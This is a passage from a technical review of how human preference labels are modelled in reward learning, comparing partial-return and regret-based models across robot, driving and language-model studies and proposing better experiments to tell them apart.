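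Kim and colleagues found that human labels often differed from scripted ones, and warned that tests with scripted labels can be misleading. In one pair, the scripted label favored the robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, while the human labeler preferred the other. A value-based model can explain the human choice, because a flipped robot is unlikely to get much further. Partial return can also explain it if the reward includes a penalty for flipping. Because the labelers' reward is unknown, the disagreement shows only that people did not add up the benchmark's reward.

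### Training agents on the assumption of regret

The regret-based algorithm for the delivery task needed the map and a list of precomputed policies, which is impractical for a robot with a camera. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way around this. (Knox is a co-author.) They use a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action is a constant α times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives it:

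A(s, a) = α ln π(a | s)

Since negative regret is the sum of the advantages, an algorithm can score a clip directly from the policy's probabilities. Suppose α is 1, future steps are not discounted, and each clip has two actions. The policy gives the actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.4, and those in clip B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels, without learning a reward function or any state values.

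The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks and no human labels. A script estimated the regret of 64-step clips from an expert agent's values and used those estimates to label which clip in each pair was preferred. With one comparison per clip, the new method beat a partial-return method on five of the six tasks when both had access to the robot's exact state. With camera images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks. These results show how well the algorithm works if people choose by regret, but they don't test whether people do, because the script based its labels on regret.

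A smaller test used the human labels from Kim and colleagues. Both papers fit a partial-return reward to those labels and then trained agents with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so their partial-return scores should be similar.

| Dataset | Partial return, Kim and colleagues | Partial return, Hejna and colleagues | Regret-based, Hejna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged runner, mixed-quality data | 11.6 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
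| One-legged runner, data with expert runs | 57.8 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
| Two-legged runner, mixed-quality data | 72.1 | 71.6 | 48.3 |
| Two-legged runner, data with expert runs | 108.3 | 99.9 | 109.2 |

In the second paper, the regret-based method did better than the partial-return method on three of the four datasets, and their scores differed by at most 23 points. But the two papers' partial-return scores on the first dataset differ by 49 points, even though the labels and the assumption about people are the same. Details of the code and training can therefore matter more than the preference model. The regret-based method also had an extra step, in which a separate network learned to predict people's choices and then labeled many more pairs.

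Hejna and colleagues learned from Kim and colleagues that a single person had labeled the clips in the third dataset by rules planned in advance, and they suspect this is why the regret-based method did badly on it. Similar written rules applied to the other runner clips, so the three good results are also weak evidence about how people choose.

An agent's score is also a poor test of a preference model because the benchmark measures success by its own reward, which may not be what the labeler had in mind. And a partial-return algorithm can train a good agent from people who choose by regret, because it can learn the advantage and treat it as reward, so success with one model doesn't rule out the other.

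This also applies to the August 2026 model by Assmus and colleagues, which they place between partial return and regret because it assumes viewers forecast the agent's current behavior instead of optimal behavior. In their robot experiments, a program calculated the agent's future reward from what the agent earned later in the same run, then simulated 50 answers for each pair. In their language experiment, a toxicity classifier compared sentences by their own toxicity and ignored what came next, so those labels did not follow the proposed model. No experiment on people seems to have tested the model directly, though it seems plausible that viewers judge an agent by what it will probably do next, especially if they don't know what the best behavior looks like.

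### People judging cars and robot arms

*Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues, October 2026) is one of the few studies outside a gridworld that compare rival rules on the same human choices. The team showed 21 people seven pairs of short videos of a car driving, seen from above, and collected 146 votes. They explained the symbols on the map and encouraged participants to use their own judgment, without teaching them a reward.

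A rule that ranked safety first, remaining distance to the target second, and path length third matched 84.9 percent of the votes. Ranking path length above remaining distance lowered this to 72.6 percent. The whole difference comes from two pairs, in which 30 of 42 votes went to the car that ended closer to the target after a longer drive.

One of these pairs is a small test of whether people look beyond the clip. Neither car reaches the target, but one travels 95 tiles and ends 29 tiles away, while the other travels 109 tiles and ends 14 away. If the only reward is −1 for each tile driven, partial return favors the shorter drive. Adding the straight-line distance left to the target gives totals of 124 and 123 tiles, so a value-based model slightly favors the longer drive, which 15 of the 21 people chose. This is weak evidence against partial return, because a split at least that uneven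 would happen about 8 percent of the time if people chose at random. Participants may also have preferred the car that ended nearer the target without thinking about the remaining drive. Both cars start in the same place, so the votes can't show whether regret or expected return better explains the choices.

In another pair from the same study, 7 of 20 people chose the car that hits a cyclist, although nobody chose the car that hits another vehicle. Pohl and colleagues think the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture. Any preference model that uses the true positions would score badly on such answers, even if it described people's judgment correctly.

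How people view the clips may also affect their preferences between robot trajectories. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback in Preference-Based Robot Learning* (2025) had each participant judge the same 25 pairs of trajectories in three interfaces. Participants sometimes reversed their preferences when the interface changed. Some reversals may not be due to the interface, since people can also contradict themselves when they see a pair twice in the same format. But the result is a reason to avoid combining labels from different interfaces, or assuming that weights fitted to paths on a map also apply to a robot arm seen in virtual reality.

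Other recent robotics papers include human judgments but fit only one preference model. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used preferences generated by a script for its main results and preferences from five volunteers for a smaller study. In some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. As with the flipped robot, they may have been looking ahead or valuing something the benchmark leaves out. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had 25 people compare robot trajectories under instructions that defined the reward. This is close to the delivery design, but the team assumed that people choose by total reward and tested ways of selecting questions.

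Many researchers still use no human labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users with different tastes and adds noise that changes 16 or 28 percent of their labels. This noise makes the simulated labels less consistent, but it doesn't reproduce a systematic habit such as favoring clips that end near the goal.

### Working around the dispute

Some researchers have changed their methods because of the gridworld results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrects flawed reward functions for tasks such as pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. It favors regret for simulating human answers, but calculating regret in these continuous tasks would have taken too much computation. The paper therefore compares whole trajectories that start and end in the same state. Total reward ranks these trajectories in the same order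 as the change in expected return.

The drawback is that each answer covers much more behavior. An insulin trajectory has 5,760 steps, and a single preference gives little information about which of them determined it. The paper suggests that this may have made its results noisier. A person would also find such a long record hard to judge, so this solution suits simulated labels better than human ones.

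For language models, the usual comparison of two responses to one prompt hardly separates the preference models. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimization, a common way to fine-tune language models on such comparisons, is a special case of their regret-based method in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state. Comparisons of longer conversations could separate the models, because a person who looks ahead may prefer a clarifying question to an immediate but incomplete answer. Knox and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning assumes everything after the current reply can be ignored, and that treating the learned function as an advantage would make this assumption unnecessary. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies regret to individual reasoning steps, on the theory that people judge an unfinished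 solution by how they expect it to continue. Its evidence is improved performance after training, which has the same weakness as the robot results.

### Taking the test out of the gridworld

A better experiment would keep the taught reward but use a richer task, such as a continuous-motion simulation in which a delivery robot crosses paved paths, grass and gravel. Subjects would learn how much reward the robot loses per second on each surface and how much it gains on arrival, then practice driving. The experimenters would randomly assign them clips of 2, 10 or 30 seconds, including pairs with different starting points. If partial return predicts preferences as well as regret does, but only for the longer clips, the gridworld result depends on how much of the task people see.

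The experimenters would need good estimates of the state values. They could train several agents independently and leave out pairs for which the agents' estimates imply different preferences. They could also ask some subjects to forecast how much more each robot would earn after the clip, then use those forecasts to test bootstrapped return and the model by Assmus and colleagues.

Tung and colleagues offer a useful way to choose the pairs. Their program changes the terrain and the trajectories to find the question whose answer would reveal the most about an unknown reward. An experimenter who has taught the reward could use the same kind of search to find out which preference model is right. If two models are equally plausible beforehand and give segment A probabilities p and q, the expected information from one answer is

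information = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. A pair with predictions of 88 and 12 percent gives 0.47 bits. A pair with predictions of 88 and 50 percent gives only 0.13, so the experimenter would need almost four times as many answers to learn as much. Some pairs should still come at random from an agent in training, because the most informative pairs may look unlike anything a labeler normally sees.

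Another group should judge the same pairs after reading only a one- or two-sentence description of the task, as the contractors did in 2017. Their answers would test the models less precisely, because the experimenters would not know what reward these people had in mind. But if they mostly chose the same clips as the trained group, it would be much less likely that the lesson had taught people to look ahead.
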